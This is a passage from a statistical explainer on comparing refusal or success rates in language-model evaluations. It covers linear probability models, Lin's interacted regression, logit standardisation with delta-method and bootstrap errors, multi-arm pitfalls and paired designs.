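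Suppose that, by chance, the new prompt gets more than its share of borderline requests. The additive model lowers the estimated effect to compensate, but no adjustment is needed because the new prompt refuses both types of request equally often. In large samples, this adjustment makes the standard error about 5% larger than it would be with no covariate.

### Lin's interacted regression

Lin's remedy is to let the covariate have a different slope in each condition. The regression is

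P(y = 1) = a + bT + cX + dT(X − X̄)

where X̄ is the mean of X over all the requests. Subtracting the mean makes b the effect at the average value of X, which in a linear model is also the average of the effects. Without that step, b would be the effect on requests with X = 0, which is 40 points in the example.

Lin explains the method with a problem from survey sampling. A researcher wants to know the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing leaves is quick and measuring their area is slow, so the researcher weighs them all but measures the area of only a sample. If the sampled leaves are lighter than average, their mean area is probably too small, and the researcher can use the relation between weight and area in the sample to estimate how much to add. In an experiment, the treated group is a sample for estimating what would happen if everyone were treated, and the control group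 is a sample for estimating what would happen if no one were, so each group needs its own correction.

Let s be the share of responses under the treatment, g1 and g0 the slopes on X within the treatment and the control, and D the treated group's mean of X minus the control group's. The interacted estimate is

r1 − r0 − [ (1 − s)g1 + s·g0 ] D

In large samples, the additive model uses approximately s·g1 + (1 − s)g0 in the square brackets, which swaps the correct shares. The smaller group's mix of requests tends to differ more from the overall mix, so its slope should get more weight, but the additive model gives it less. In the example, the correct factor is 0.1 × 40 = 4 points, while the additive model's factor is 36. If borderline requests are 10 percentage points more common in the treated group, the interacted model changes the estimate by 0.4 points and the additive model changes it by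 3.6.

Lin proves that, in large samples, the interacted estimate is at least as precise as both the plain difference in rates and the additive estimate. The reduction in variance relative to the plain difference, with one covariate, is

[ (1 − s)g1 + s·g0 ]² × Var(X) / [ n·s(1 − s) ]

which cannot be negative. In the earlier benchmark, where the refusal rate rose from 10% to 50% in one half and from 50% to 90% in the other, both slopes are 40 points. With random assignment to two equal conditions, the variance falls from 0.84/n to 0.68/n and the standard error by about 10%.

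When the two conditions have the same number of responses, the additive model is as precise as the interacted one in large samples, because it under-corrects one rate and over-corrects the other by amounts that cancel. Freedman had already found that adjustment does no harm in this case, but Lin notes that many summaries of his papers omit this finding. Lin also shows that robust standard errors are either valid or too large in large samples, with or without the interaction. These results require each condition to have many more responses than the regression has covariates, which rules out a long list of covariates on a benchmark of 36 prompts.

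Lin still agrees with Freedman that researchers should report the plain rates first. An analyst who can choose among many sets of covariates could search for the one that gives the most pleasing result. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats Lin's regression as one of a family of adjustments, some of which use nonlinear models.

### When treated shares differ between groups

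So far every request had the same chance of getting the new prompt, so the additive model was imprecise but aimed at the right number. It aims at the wrong one when the treated share varies between groups whose effects also vary. Suppose the developer is more cautious with borderline requests and gives the new prompt to 50% of routine requests but only 10% of borderline ones:

| | Refused, old prompt | Refused, new prompt | Effect |
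|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (1,000) | 50 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 40 points |
| Borderline (1,000) | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |

The average effect over the 2,000 requests is still 20 points. The raw rates differ by only 14.3 points (500/1,400 under the old prompt and 300/600 under the new one) because the new prompt got mostly routine requests. Additive least squares gives 29.4 points, even though adding X should correct for this imbalance.

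With n requests in a group, a treated share of e and an effect of τ, the additive coefficient is

b = Σ n·e(1 − e)τ / Σ n·e(1 − e)

The weights are 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 for routine requests and 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90 for borderline ones, so b = (250 × 40 + 90 × 0)/340 = 29.4. Least squares puts the most weight on groups with an even split, where the comparison is most precise. This weighting would be sensible if the effect were the same in both groups, as the additive model assumes.

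The interacted model gives b = 20 and d = −40, so its estimated effect is 20 + 40 × 0.5 = 40 points for routine requests and 20 − 40 × 0.5 = 0 for borderline ones. Lin notes that with a categorical covariate, the method amounts to taking the difference in rates within each category and averaging these differences, weighted by category size.

A balanced design also avoids the problem. If each group has the same treated share, e(1 − e) is the same across groups and the additive model also gives 20 points. A benchmark that runs every prompt equally often under both conditions has this balance, so the plain, additive and interacted regressions return the same coefficient. The weights can matter when evaluators analyse logs of real use or staged rollouts, or when many runs of a benchmark have failed under one condition.

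### Fitted values outside 0 to 1

The linear model can predict impossible probabilities, such as the 106% in the earlier example, and this is the best-known objection to it. This cannot happen when the treatment is the only predictor, because the fitted values are then the observed rates in each group.

*Using linear models for your randomised controlled trials with binary outcomes*, a behavioural economics blog post from the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, distinguishes prediction from the estimation of effects. A straight line is a poor way to predict from someone's age whether they will pass a test. In a randomised trial, though, the analyst wants only the coefficient on the treatment. Random assignment keeps the treatment unrelated to age, so modelling age with the wrong shape does not bias that estimate. The post also calls the linear model more accurate than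 the logit, but this cannot be true when the treatment is the only predictor, because the two models then give identical rates.

An analyst can still get probabilities between 0 and 1 from a linear regression. Statistical Horizons' *better predicted probabilities* describes a conversion that multiplies the least-squares slopes by K, the sample size divided by the sum of squared residuals, and adjusts the intercept. For DeepSeek R1, K is 360/61.5 = 5.85, which turns the coefficient of 0.161 into 0.943, close to the logit coefficient of 0.940. The converted model gives rates of 15.0% and 31.2%, compared with observed rates of 15.0% and 31.1%. The theory behind the conversion assumes normally distributed predictors, so it will not always work this well.

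The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve matters more when the probabilities extend close to 0 or 1. In *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, von Hippel (2015) points out that the log-odds are almost a linear function of the probability between 0.20 and 0.80. A straight line that meets the logistic curve at those two probabilities stays within 1.7 percentage points of it between them. For a line from 0.01 to 0.99, the largest gap is about 17 points. As a rule of thumb, he recommends the linear model when the modelled probabilities lie between about 0.20 and 0.80, and a logit or another nonlinear model when they are extreme, as with fraudulent bank transactions.

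Readers of the post objected that an analyst doesn't know these probabilities before fitting a model and that the cut-offs are arbitrary. The rule is also difficult to use in AI evaluations because it applies to the probability for each combination of covariates, and an overall refusal rate of 50% can come from prompts that a language model nearly always refuses and others that it nearly always answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 24 of the 36 protein-design prompts every time. But an evaluator who only wants the difference between two rates can use the linear model whatever those rates are, because there is no curve to approximate.

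### Unequal variances

Analysts usually handle the unequal variance of binary outcomes with robust standard errors. Von Hippel considers the problem minor in his recommended range, where the variance, p(1 − p), stays between 0.16 and 0.25.

In *Zombie Econometrics*, a set of slides against the linear probability model, Greene and Wilson ask what a robust standard error is supposed to be robust to without a valid model behind it. For two rates, though, the HC2 formula needs no assumption about how the probability depends on anything else, as long as the responses in each condition are independent, because it estimates the variance separately from each condition's responses.

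### Inconsistency

An estimator is inconsistent if its error does not vanish as the sample grows. Horrace and Oaxaca (2005), in *Results on the Bias and Inconsistency of Ordinary Least Squares*, gave conditions under which least squares is unbiased and consistent for the linear probability model. They assume that the probability equals a linear combination of the predictors, called the index, when the index is between 0 and 1. The probability is 0 when the index is lower and 1 when it is higher, so its graph is a ramp. Unless the index is always between 0 and 1, least squares is in general biased and inconsistent for the slopes of the ramp. Giles (2012), in *another gripe about linear probability*, used this result to argue for the logit and related models in ordinary cross-sectional data.

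Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2025), in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, reply that the slope of the ramp is the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose the index is 0.9 under the control and 1.2 under the treatment. Because the ramp is capped at 100%, the probability rises from 90% to 100%, an effect of 10 points. Least squares converges on 0.10, the effect the evaluator wants to know, but it counts as inconsistent by Horrace and Oaxaca's standard because the ramp coefficient is 0.30. Chen and colleagues see no more reason to fault least squares for this than for failing to recover the coefficients of a logit.

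Chen and colleagues propose to judge the linear model by the average partial effect, which is the change in probability associated with a change in one predictor, averaged over the population. Least squares recovers this effect exactly in three cases. The first is when the index always stays between 0 and 1. The second is when the predictors are indicators for mutually exclusive groups that cover everyone, as when each response belongs to one of several conditions. The third is when the predictors jointly follow a normal distribution. Least squares then converges on the average partial effects for a wide class of curves, even when the index is almost always outside the interval from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues know of no general theory of how close the least squares estimates will be to the average partial effects in other cases.

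Many researchers check how many fitted values fall between 0 and 1 and trust the linear model if most of them do. Chen and colleagues tested this habit by simulating 10,000 data sets of 1,000 observations, with one continuous and one binary predictor and a ramp as the true curve. Two of their designs give these average effects, in percentage points:

| | Symmetric continuous predictor | Skewed continuous predictor |
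|---|---|---|
| Fitted values outside 0 to 1 | 18% | 3% |
| Continuous predictor: truth | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Least squares | 32.0 | 14.9 |
| Logit | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Binary predictor: truth | 40.0 | 18.3 |
| Least squares | 41.9 | 19.1 |
| Logit | 40.4 | 18.4 |

In the symmetric design, the least squares estimates are close to the true values, even though nearly a fifth of the fitted values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the skewed design, almost all the fitted values fall inside that range, but the estimated effect of the continuous predictor is off by about a sixth. Having almost all fitted values between 0 and 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good estimate.

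Chen and colleagues describe least squares as notably worse than the other methods in the skewed design. That is true for the binary predictor, but for the continuous one, the logit's error is slightly larger than that of least squares and in the opposite direction. In a more extreme version of the design, where the true value is 19.8 points, the logit is closer, with an estimate of 22.0 compared with 13.0 for least squares.

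The two predictors in these simulations are correlated, so an error in modeling the effect of one distorts the estimate for the other. If an evaluator instead assigns conditions at random, with the same probability for every prompt, the condition is unrelated to the covariates. Its least-squares coefficient then converges to the average treatment effect, however skewed the covariates are.

Comparisons without random assignment lack this protection. Chen and colleagues reanalysed 1,976 mortgage applications to estimate how much being white raised the probability of approval. Their models included 22 covariates, many of them skewed, and an interaction between each covariate and race. The linear model gives an estimate of 5.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.8, and the logit gives 7.1 with a standard error of 2.2. The true effect is unknown, but the logit fits the approvals better.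 Chen and colleagues advise researchers to try a nonlinear estimator as a general rule. Comparing two language models using logs of real conversations poses much the same problem, so a nonlinear estimator is worth trying there too.

Horrace and Oaxaca suggested dropping the observations with fitted values below 0 or above 1 and running the regression again. Chen and colleagues found that doing this once did not necessarily help. Repeating it until all remaining fitted values are between 0 and 1 gives the same estimates as using nonlinear least squares to fit a ramp, a straight line that flattens at 0 and 1.

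### The charge of incoherence

Greene and Wilson's main argument is that the linear probability model describes no process that could generate data. Textbooks often write the model as y = a + bT + ε, where ε is a random error. If an analyst draws ε from a continuous distribution and adds it to a + bT, the result will not be a one or a zero. To get a binary outcome, ε has to be either −(a + bT) or 1 − (a + bT), which means choosing the outcome first and then calculating the error from it.

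Greene and Wilson also give a version that works, in which y is 1 if a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is smaller than a + bT. This requires a and a + b to be probabilities, which they always are because each is a rate. With covariates, the sum has to stay between 0 and 1 for every combination of values, which Greene and Wilson consider impossible in any serious application.

For a single randomised treatment, they concede that least squares gives the same difference in rates as the definition of conditional probability, direct maximum likelihood and a probit. They conclude that the linear model has no special claim to be right in this case and is "just algebra, not a model". A defender can accept that description, since estimating the average treatment effect requires only the difference in rates and random assignment.

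Greene and Wilson's evidence against the linear model with covariates is more troubling. In data on 1,270 German firms over five years, they estimated how the probability of an innovation depends on the share of imports in the firm's industry. The average partial effect is 0.40 with a probit and 0.44 with a logit, but the linear coefficient is 0.09. In German health data, however, the linear model and six nonlinear ones all give an effect of about 13 percentage points for being female on the probability of seeing a doctor. Nobody knows the true effect of the import share, and a probit and a logit are so alike that their agreement is weak evidence that both are right. But Greene and Wilson are right to ask what a researcher who trusts the linear model only because it usually agrees with the probit should do when the two disagree.

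### The argument from experiments

In *Logistic or linear*, Gomila makes the case for the linear model to psychologists who run experiments. Gomila argues that logits and probits are "often neither optimal nor justified" for estimating the causal effect of an experimental treatment. Researchers have to take extra steps to make the coefficients from these models interpretable, and the results are often still hard to understand. According to Khoudary's summary, Gomila considers the standard objections to the linear model mostly irrelevant to psychology because psychologists mainly want to estimate causal effects.

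Greene and Wilson object to Gomila's statement that a coefficient of 0.01 means a rise of one percentage point. They cite a study of cheating by teachers in which about 1% of the outcomes were ones and a linear coefficient was 0.057. They write that a rise from 1% to 7% is an effect of 600%, not 6%. But that rise is both 6 percentage points and an increase of 600%, so Gomila's statement is correct and the disagreement is about which measure to report.

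*Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a correspondent who raises a better objection by asking when anyone would estimate a causal effect without also caring about what could happen later. Developers usually do care, since they test a system prompt to decide whether to deploy it. The average effect of 20 points in the example above holds for an equal mix of routine and borderline requests. If 90% of the requests in deployment are routine, the average effect is 36 points, and to calculate it the developer needs the separate effects of 40 points on routine requests and 0 on borderline ones. The developer can get these from the interacted linear model but not from a single coefficient.

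Not all supporters of the linear model object to probit or logit models. The economist Bellemare (2013), whose defence of the linear model Greene and Wilson attack, wrote that there is no harm in estimating either one when the treatment is randomly assigned.

### An experiment with GPT-5

*Scaling In, Not Up?* illustrates the argument in research on language models. In each run, GPT-5 read a footnote from a 1975 sociology article and proposed five interpretations. The prompt either asked for the interpretations directly or led up to them in four steps, and it included no examples, examples that suited the footnote, or examples that did not. Each of the six combinations ran 15 times, which produced 450 interpretations. The researcher coded which of 21 recurring ideas each one contained and fitted a linear probability model for each idea.

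The supplement lists two drawbacks of the linear model: its variances are unequal, and it can give fitted values outside 0 to 1. It describes both as secondary because the aim is to estimate differences in probability between experimental conditions. To handle the unequal variances, it uses robust standard errors, clustered by run because the five interpretations in a run may resemble each other. Fitted values outside 0 to 1 cannot occur in this regression, because it has six coefficients for six combinations and so reproduces the observed rates exactly.

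The most common idea was that the footnote justified a temporary, flexible use of two technical terms. Across the three framings, it appeared in 39%, 40% and 47% of the interpretations under the four-step prompt and in 53%, 44% and 55% under the direct prompt. The averages are 41.8% and 50.7%, so the four-step prompt lowered the rate by 8.9 points. A simple combination of the linear model's coefficients gives the same difference.

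Another idea was that the footnote presents the distinction between the terms as settled consensus. It appeared in none of the 75 interpretations from one of the six combinations. The linear model estimates a rate of 0% for that combination, while a logit with the same six terms has no finite estimate for it. But the 75 residuals from the linear model are all zero, so the robust standard error for that rate is also zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

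## Getting an average effect out of a logit model

Converting a logit coefficient to percentage points also requires the prompts' starting rates. Standardisation therefore uses the whole fitted model to predict each prompt's probability under both conditions, then averages the differences. Epidemiologists also call this method g-computation, and economists call the result an average partial effect.

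### Predicting, then averaging

*Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials* (2023) gives the procedure as an algorithm. Let F be the function that converts log-odds to a probability. As before, T is the condition and X is a covariate.

1. Fit the logit to all the responses, which gives a, b and c.
2. For every prompt, whichever condition it actually had, calculate F(a + b + cX), its predicted probability under the treatment, and F(a + cX), its predicted probability under the control.
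3. Average each set of predictions over all N prompts.
4. Subtract the control average from the treatment average.

In one line, the estimate is

D = (1/N) Σ [ F(a + b + cX) − F(a + cX) ]

The earlier benchmark has two equal groups of prompts, A and B. With X equal to 1 for group B, the logit model fits the benchmark's refusal rates exactly when a = −2.20, b = ln 9 = 2.20 and c = 2.20.

| | Log-odds, control | Log-odds, treatment | Predicted rate, control | Predicted rate, treatment | Difference |
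|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −2.20 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Group B | 0 | 2.20 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Average | | | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

The averaging has to come after the predictions. Averaging X first and then making a single pair of predictions gives a difference of 50 points, which overstates the average effect by a quarter.

### The standard error

The estimate D depends on a, b and c, so it inherits their uncertainty. The delta method approximates D by a straight line in the coefficients near their estimated values. Let g_j be the change in D for a small change in coefficient j, per unit, and let V_jk be the covariance of coefficients j and k, which is the variance when j and k are the same. Software reports V along with the coefficients. Then

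Var(D) ≈ Σ_j Σ_k g_j g_k V_jk

Suppose each group in the example has 100 independent responses under each condition. D rises by 0.17 per unit of b, falls by 0.08 per unit of c and does not change with a. The variances of b and c are both 0.0756 and their covariance is 0.0356, so

Var(D) ≈ 0.17² × 0.0756 + 0.08² × 0.0756 − 2 × 0.17 × 0.08 × 0.0356 = 0.0017

and the standard error is the square root, 4.1 percentage points.

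The bootstrap estimates the standard error without this algebra. The analyst resamples the original prompts with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, then refits the logit and recalculates D. After a thousand or so rounds, the standard deviation of the D values serves as the standard error.

The two methods can answer different questions, because the delta method, in the form above, keeps the list of prompts fixed and the bootstrap varies it. If the predicted effect differs between prompts, the average effect would change with another sample of prompts. This adds to the variance of the estimate by roughly the variance of the effects across prompts divided by the number of prompts. (It adds nothing in the example, where every effect is 40 points.) An evaluator who wants to generalise to a population of prompts needs this extra term. *Robust Variance Estimation for Covariate-Adjusted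 Unconditional Treatment Effect in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023) gives an explicit formula for a population effect and an R package, RobinCar, that calculates it. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes six versions of standardisation, which differ mainly in how they estimate the variance.

### Without covariates

If the condition is the only predictor, the logit model reproduces the observed rates, so the standardised estimate is r1 − r0, the same as the linear coefficient.

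The large-sample standard errors agree as well. The logit's estimate of the log-odds in a condition with n responses has a variance of 1/[n·r(1 − r)]. Near the rate r, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by r(1 − r) times as much, so the delta method multiplies the variance by the square of that factor:

[ r(1 − r) ]² / [ n·r(1 − r) ] = r(1 − r)/n

Adding this quantity across the two conditions gives the usual variance of a difference between two independent rates. In large samples, this is practically the same as the linear model's HC2 variance.

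*Causal inference with logistic regression* (Kurz, 2023) works through this case with 400 participants from a London trial of an internet service for testing for sexually transmitted infections. In the control group 23.9% took a test, compared with 42.9% of those who received a link to the service. The logit coefficient is 0.873, and the standardised difference is 19.0 percentage points with a standard error of 4.6, the same as the difference between the raw rates. Kurz warns against putting the coefficient itself through F, because the result, 0.705, is neither a rate nor a difference between rates.

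### Freedman's objection

Covariates make the logit harder to defend. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, points out that random assignment justifies only a comparison of the two observed rates. The logit also assumes that the log-odds are linear in the covariates and that the treatment shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, and randomisation guarantees neither. If these assumptions are false, it is unclear what the treatment coefficient estimates.

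Freedman assumes that researchers want to estimate the marginal log odds ratio, and shows that the logit coefficient generally does not estimate it, however large the sample. Even when the logit model is correct, the coefficient differs from the marginal log odds ratio because of non-collapsibility. When the model is wrong, the coefficient converges to whichever value makes the model fit best.

Freedman illustrates this with simulated experiments. Each subject has two random numbers, U and V, between 0 and 1. Under the control the outcome is 1 if U is above 1/2, and under the treatment it is 1 if U + V is above 3/4. The true rates are about 50% and 72%. The treatment helps about a quarter of the subjects and harms about one in 32, and a logit of this form does not allow both. Freedman gave the treatment to a random 75% of 5,000 subjects and fitted a logit with V as the covariate. Over 1,000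 random assignments, the coefficient averaged 1.134, compared with a true marginal log odds ratio of 0.939. These correspond to odds ratios of 3.1 and 2.6. When he used U + V as the covariate, the coefficient rose to around 3 while the true marginal log odds ratio stayed near 1.

### Why the average survives a wrong model

The remedy in Freedman's paper is to average the predicted probabilities under each condition. These averages, which he calls plug-in estimates, converge to the true rates even if the logit model is wrong. He credits Lim with conjecturing this result in 1999. In the simulation above, the log odds ratio calculated from the plug-in estimates averaged 0.937.

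The proof starts from the equations that define the maximum-likelihood estimates, known as the score equations. A response with outcome y and fitted probability p contributes y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. The derivative of this expression with respect to the log-odds is simply y − p. Since a enters the log-odds of every response and b those of the treated responses, setting the two derivatives to zero gives

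Σ_all (y − p) = 0 and Σ_treated (y − p) = 0

The mean prediction among the treated responses must therefore equal their observed rate, and the same follows for the control responses by subtraction.

Standardisation averages the treatment predictions over all the prompts, including those run only under the control. If X has the same distribution in both conditions, including the control prompts doesn't change the average, so the standardised treatment rate equals the observed treatment rate. Random assignment makes the two distributions nearly the same in a large sample, and the observed rate converges to the true one. None of this depends on the log-odds being linear in X.

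The example with routine and borderline requests shows how wrong the model can be. The new system prompt's odds ratio is 9 for routine requests and 1 for borderline ones, and an additive logit has room for only one. If both types are equally common and half of each gets the new prompt, the logit settles on these rates:

| | True, control | Fitted, control | True, treatment | Fitted, treatment | True effect | Fitted effect |
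|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% | 20.9% | 50% | 39.1% | 40 points | 18.2 points |
| Borderline | 50% | 39.1% | 50% | 60.9% | 0 points | 21.8 points |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |

Every fitted rate in the first two rows is off by about 11 points, and the fitted effects for the two types are badly wrong, but the average effect is exactly right. The coefficient depends partly on the design of the experiment. It corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.4 here, but would correspond to 2.8 if only a tenth of the requests got the new prompt, even with the language model behaving the same way. Freedman found the same dependence in his simulations and called it surprising. The standardised effect is 20 points in both designs.

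Statisticians now often call the logit a "working model" in this setting. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (2026) notes that the model need not be correct in a randomised trial. *Logistic Regression in Randomized Trials?* (Yasenov, 2026) provides R and Python code for the plug-in calculation.

A benchmark that runs every prompt equally often under both conditions is perfectly balanced, so the standardised logit returns the raw difference in rates whatever covariates it contains. Live traffic may not be even roughly balanced. In the earlier rollout, routine requests got the new prompt more often than borderline ones. The true effect was 20 points, but standardising an additive logit gives 30.3, no better than the additive linear model's 29.4. Fitting a separate logit to each condition, or adding an interaction between condition and request type,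 reproduces all four rates and gives 20.

### Why the probit lacks the guarantee

A probit replaces F with the cumulative normal distribution, whose curve has almost the same shape. Its score equations differ in one respect. For any such curve, with slope f at probability p, each gap between outcome and prediction carries a weight:

Σ (y − p) × f / [ p(1 − p) ] = 0

The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so the weight is always 1. For the normal curve, the weight is 1.60 at a probability of 50% and 2.69 at 99%. The probit therefore matches a weighted average of the predictions to a weighted average of the outcomes, but the plain averages can differ.

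In practice the error is small. Freedman confirmed numerically that the probit's plug-in estimates are inconsistent, but found little bias. For the routine and borderline requests, with half of each under the new prompt, an additive probit gives an average effect of 20.4 points instead of 20.0, and more data would not remove the difference. An evaluator who already has a probit result need not worry much about this, but has no reason to prefer a probit for a new analysis of a randomised condition.

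Econometricians call the logit the canonical link for binary outcomes, meaning the one link function for which the score equations take the unweighted form. Several other common distributions also have a canonical link. *Revisiting regression adjustment in experiments with heterogeneous treatment effects* (Negi and Wooldridge, 2021) proposes a class of nonlinear adjustments that stay consistent no matter how wrong the model for the mean is. *Robust and Efficient Estimation of Potential Outcome Means under Random Assignment* (2020) extends the approach to more than two treatments and bases the consistency guarantee on the use of a canonical link.

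### Whether adjustment improves precision

Many trial statisticians used to avoid adjusting for covariates when the outcome was binary. Moore and van der Laan (2007), in *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, attribute this to a literature that found covariate-adjusted logit estimates less efficient than unadjusted ones. Adjustment does make the treatment coefficient less precise. In Kurz's data, adding age, gender, ethnicity and other covariates raised its standard error from 0.219 to 0.239.

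Adjusting a logit model for group changes the quantity that the treatment coefficient estimates. In the benchmark with 100 responses per group and condition, adjustment raises the coefficient from 1.69 to 2.20 and its standard error from 0.22 to 0.27, so the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error rises slightly, from 7.8 to 8.0. The standardised effect stays at 40 points, while its standard error falls from 4.6 points to 4.1. Lin's interacted linear regression reduces the standard error by the same proportion, about 10%, in this benchmark.

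Rosenblum and van der Laan (2010) prove that a family of model-based estimators is unbiased in large samples, even when the working model is arbitrarily misspecified. The estimators are also locally efficient, meaning they have the smallest possible large-sample variance when the working model is correct. For one model in the family, a Poisson regression with no interactions, the treatment coefficient itself estimates the marginal log rate ratio, so no averaging is needed. The logit coefficient lacks this property because the odds ratio is non-collapsible.

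Guo and Basse (2020), in *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator*, construct confidence intervals for nonlinear adjustment whose validity depends only on randomisation. These intervals are narrower than the usual least-squares ones when the nonlinear model fits the data better, but an evaluator can lose precision when it fits worse. In Freedman's main simulation, the plug-in estimates had slightly larger variance than the raw rates, but they had smaller variance when he used the more informative covariate. Negi and Wooldridge also prove Lin's large-sample guarantee for linear adjustment. Their proof does not extend to nonlinear models, although they found worthwhile gains from the logit in simulations.

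### What the logit offers beyond the average

If an evaluator wants only the average effect over a balanced benchmark, a logit model gives the same number as a linear model but takes extra steps. The logit model has advantages when the evaluator also wants something else.

A logit model can be used to predict the effect on a particular kind of prompt. Suppose everyday requests make up 80% of deployment and groups A and B make up 10% each, and the language model refuses 1% of everyday requests under the old system prompt. If the benchmark's odds ratio of 9 also holds for everyday requests, the new system prompt raises their refusal rate to 8.3%, and the average effect in deployment is 13.9 points, compared with 40 on the benchmark. Randomisation on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that the odds ratio is the same for everyday requests.

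Gelman argues similarly in *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes*. He calls the argument that causal inference favours linear regression "a complete red herring", since a causal effect is a difference between two predictions. For binary data he prefers the logit, which he expects to use the data better, especially when they are sparse. He adds that the choice often makes little difference to an average and matters most for individual predictions. He computes the logit's average predictive comparisons, which are closely related to the standardised effect, and checks them against the linear coefficients. An appreciable difference is a reason to look at the data again, because the results may be sensitive to reasonable modelling choices. This at least answers Greene and Wilson's question about what to do when two models disagree. He thinks someone willing to run only one regression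 and read off its coefficients would do better with the linear one.

Gelman also lists cases where both models fail. Neither can fit a U-shaped relationship unless the analyst adds a squared term. A logit model's probabilities also approach 0 and 1 at the extremes, so it will fit badly if, for example, an attack's success rate levels off at 60% as the attacker adds more effort.

Logit models are also easy to combine with multilevel structure and priors. A multilevel model gives each prompt its own baseline but pulls the baselines towards their common average, most strongly for prompts with few responses. Because this happens on the log-odds scale, the predicted probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. A prior can stabilise coefficients that the data barely determine, which matters most when an outcome almost never or almost always occurs.

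Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, recommend this approach for comparing language models. In their data, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each attempted 25 R programming tasks three times, and a grader scored every answer as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Kuhn and Couch fitted an ordinal logit, which extends the logit to ordered categories, with a random intercept for each task to estimate its difficulty. For a pass-or-fail score, they would use logistic regression.

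The odds of a higher score were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT 4.1. The slides label the interval from 0.92 to 3.26 as 95%, but it matches their p-value of 0.156 only if it is a 90% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.7. A Bayesian version of the model gives a 92.3% probability that Claude is better, which Kuhn and Couch find much easier to interpret than a confidence interval. This result reflects the same evidence as the p-value, since one minus half the p-value is 92.2%. The only prior in their code is on the thresholds between scores, so the example doesn't show what an informative prior could add.

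Kuhn and Couch describe Miller's error-bar formulas for evaluations as statistically correct but "very myopic", because existing regression models cover nearly every variation of the problem. That is a fair point about complicated designs, but Miller's formulas apply directly to a difference in average scores, and the slides never convert the odds ratio of 1.73 into such a difference. To do so, an analyst would have to standardise over the models' predictions for the tasks, including the random intercepts.

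### More than two conditions

A regression comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude, with GPT as the baseline, needs one indicator for Gemini and one for Claude. In designs like this, a common way of calculating average effects gives wrong estimates. *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome* (Curran, Meyer and Wu, 2026) explains the error using an example with two vaccines. Immunity is 5% without a vaccine, 25% with vaccine 1 and 45% with vaccine 2, so vaccine 1 raises immunity by 20 percentage points.

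The usual average partial effect switches the indicator for vaccine 1 on and off for everyone in the sample and leaves the indicator for vaccine 2 unchanged. For people who received vaccine 2, this compares vaccine 2 alone with both vaccines together, a combination that nobody received. A probit predicts 80% immunity for the combination, which implies an effect of 35 points instead of the correct 20. If half of the sample received vaccine 2, averaging the two figures overstates the effect of vaccine 1 by 38%. If 90% did, the overstatement is 68%. Curran and colleagues use probits throughout and say that the problem extends to logits. In this example, a logit makes the problem worse. It predicts 84% immunity for the combination and overstates the effect by 47% and 85% in the same two cases.

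The size and direction of the error depend on the third group. With three equal groups, the probit's error disappears when immunity under vaccine 2 is about 5% or 75%. The probit overstates the effect between those rates and understates it outside them. The linear model doesn't have this problem because its coefficient is the same wherever the analyst evaluates it.

Curran and colleagues recommend fitting the regression on the whole sample but averaging only over the two groups being compared. Setting the indicator for vaccine 2 to zero for everyone also works. Standardisation as defined above already does this, because it predicts each prompt's probability under one condition and then under the other, never under two at once. An analyst who uses separate indicators must check that the software does the same.

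To see how much this matters, they recalculated results from nine economics papers, eight from a search of leading journals and one of their own. In the four papers that compare several groups or treatment arms, the full-sample average differed from the corrected one at the 10% significance level for 13 of 32 outcomes, and the linear coefficient differed from the corrected average for 6. Across all nine papers, the gap for the main outcome ranged from zero to 115%, and exceeded 20% in three. Among the papers with several groups, the largest and most significant gaps came from an experiment on dental patients with many treatment arms whose effects differed. An evaluation of a dozen system-prompt variants would have the same features.

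The other five papers use difference-in-differences, where the effect of interest applies only to the treated group after treatment. In these papers, 9 of 25 outcomes differed significantly. In a simulation with a true effect of 5.2 points and groups of equal size, Curran and colleagues report that the full-sample probit average is 75% too low. This figure matches an average that counts untreated observations as having no effect. Their formula for the full-sample average would instead give 12 points, more than twice the true effect. Because the simulated outcomes follow a probit, the linear coefficient has the wrong sign, at about −0.8 points.

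Randomisation does not prevent the error when an experiment has three or more conditions. With only two conditions, every response belongs to one of the two being compared, so the full-sample average is the standardised effect. Curran and colleagues therefore excluded trials with a single treatment arm from their search.

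## Running the same prompts under both conditions

In most benchmarks, a language model gets the same prompts under both conditions, so each response under one condition can be paired with a response under the other. Comparing responses within pairs leaves the estimated risk difference unchanged but usually makes it much more precise. For the odds ratio, three common calculations can give three very different values from the same responses.

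Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts once under condition A, a new system prompt, and once under condition B, the old one:

| | Refused under B | Answered under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused under A | 140 | 15 | 155 |
| Answered under A | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The refusal rate is 77.5% under A and 72.5% under B, a risk difference of 5 percentage points.

### Paired differences

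The usual formula for two independent rates gives this difference a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 13.5. That formula treats the 400 responses as if they came from 400 unrelated prompts.

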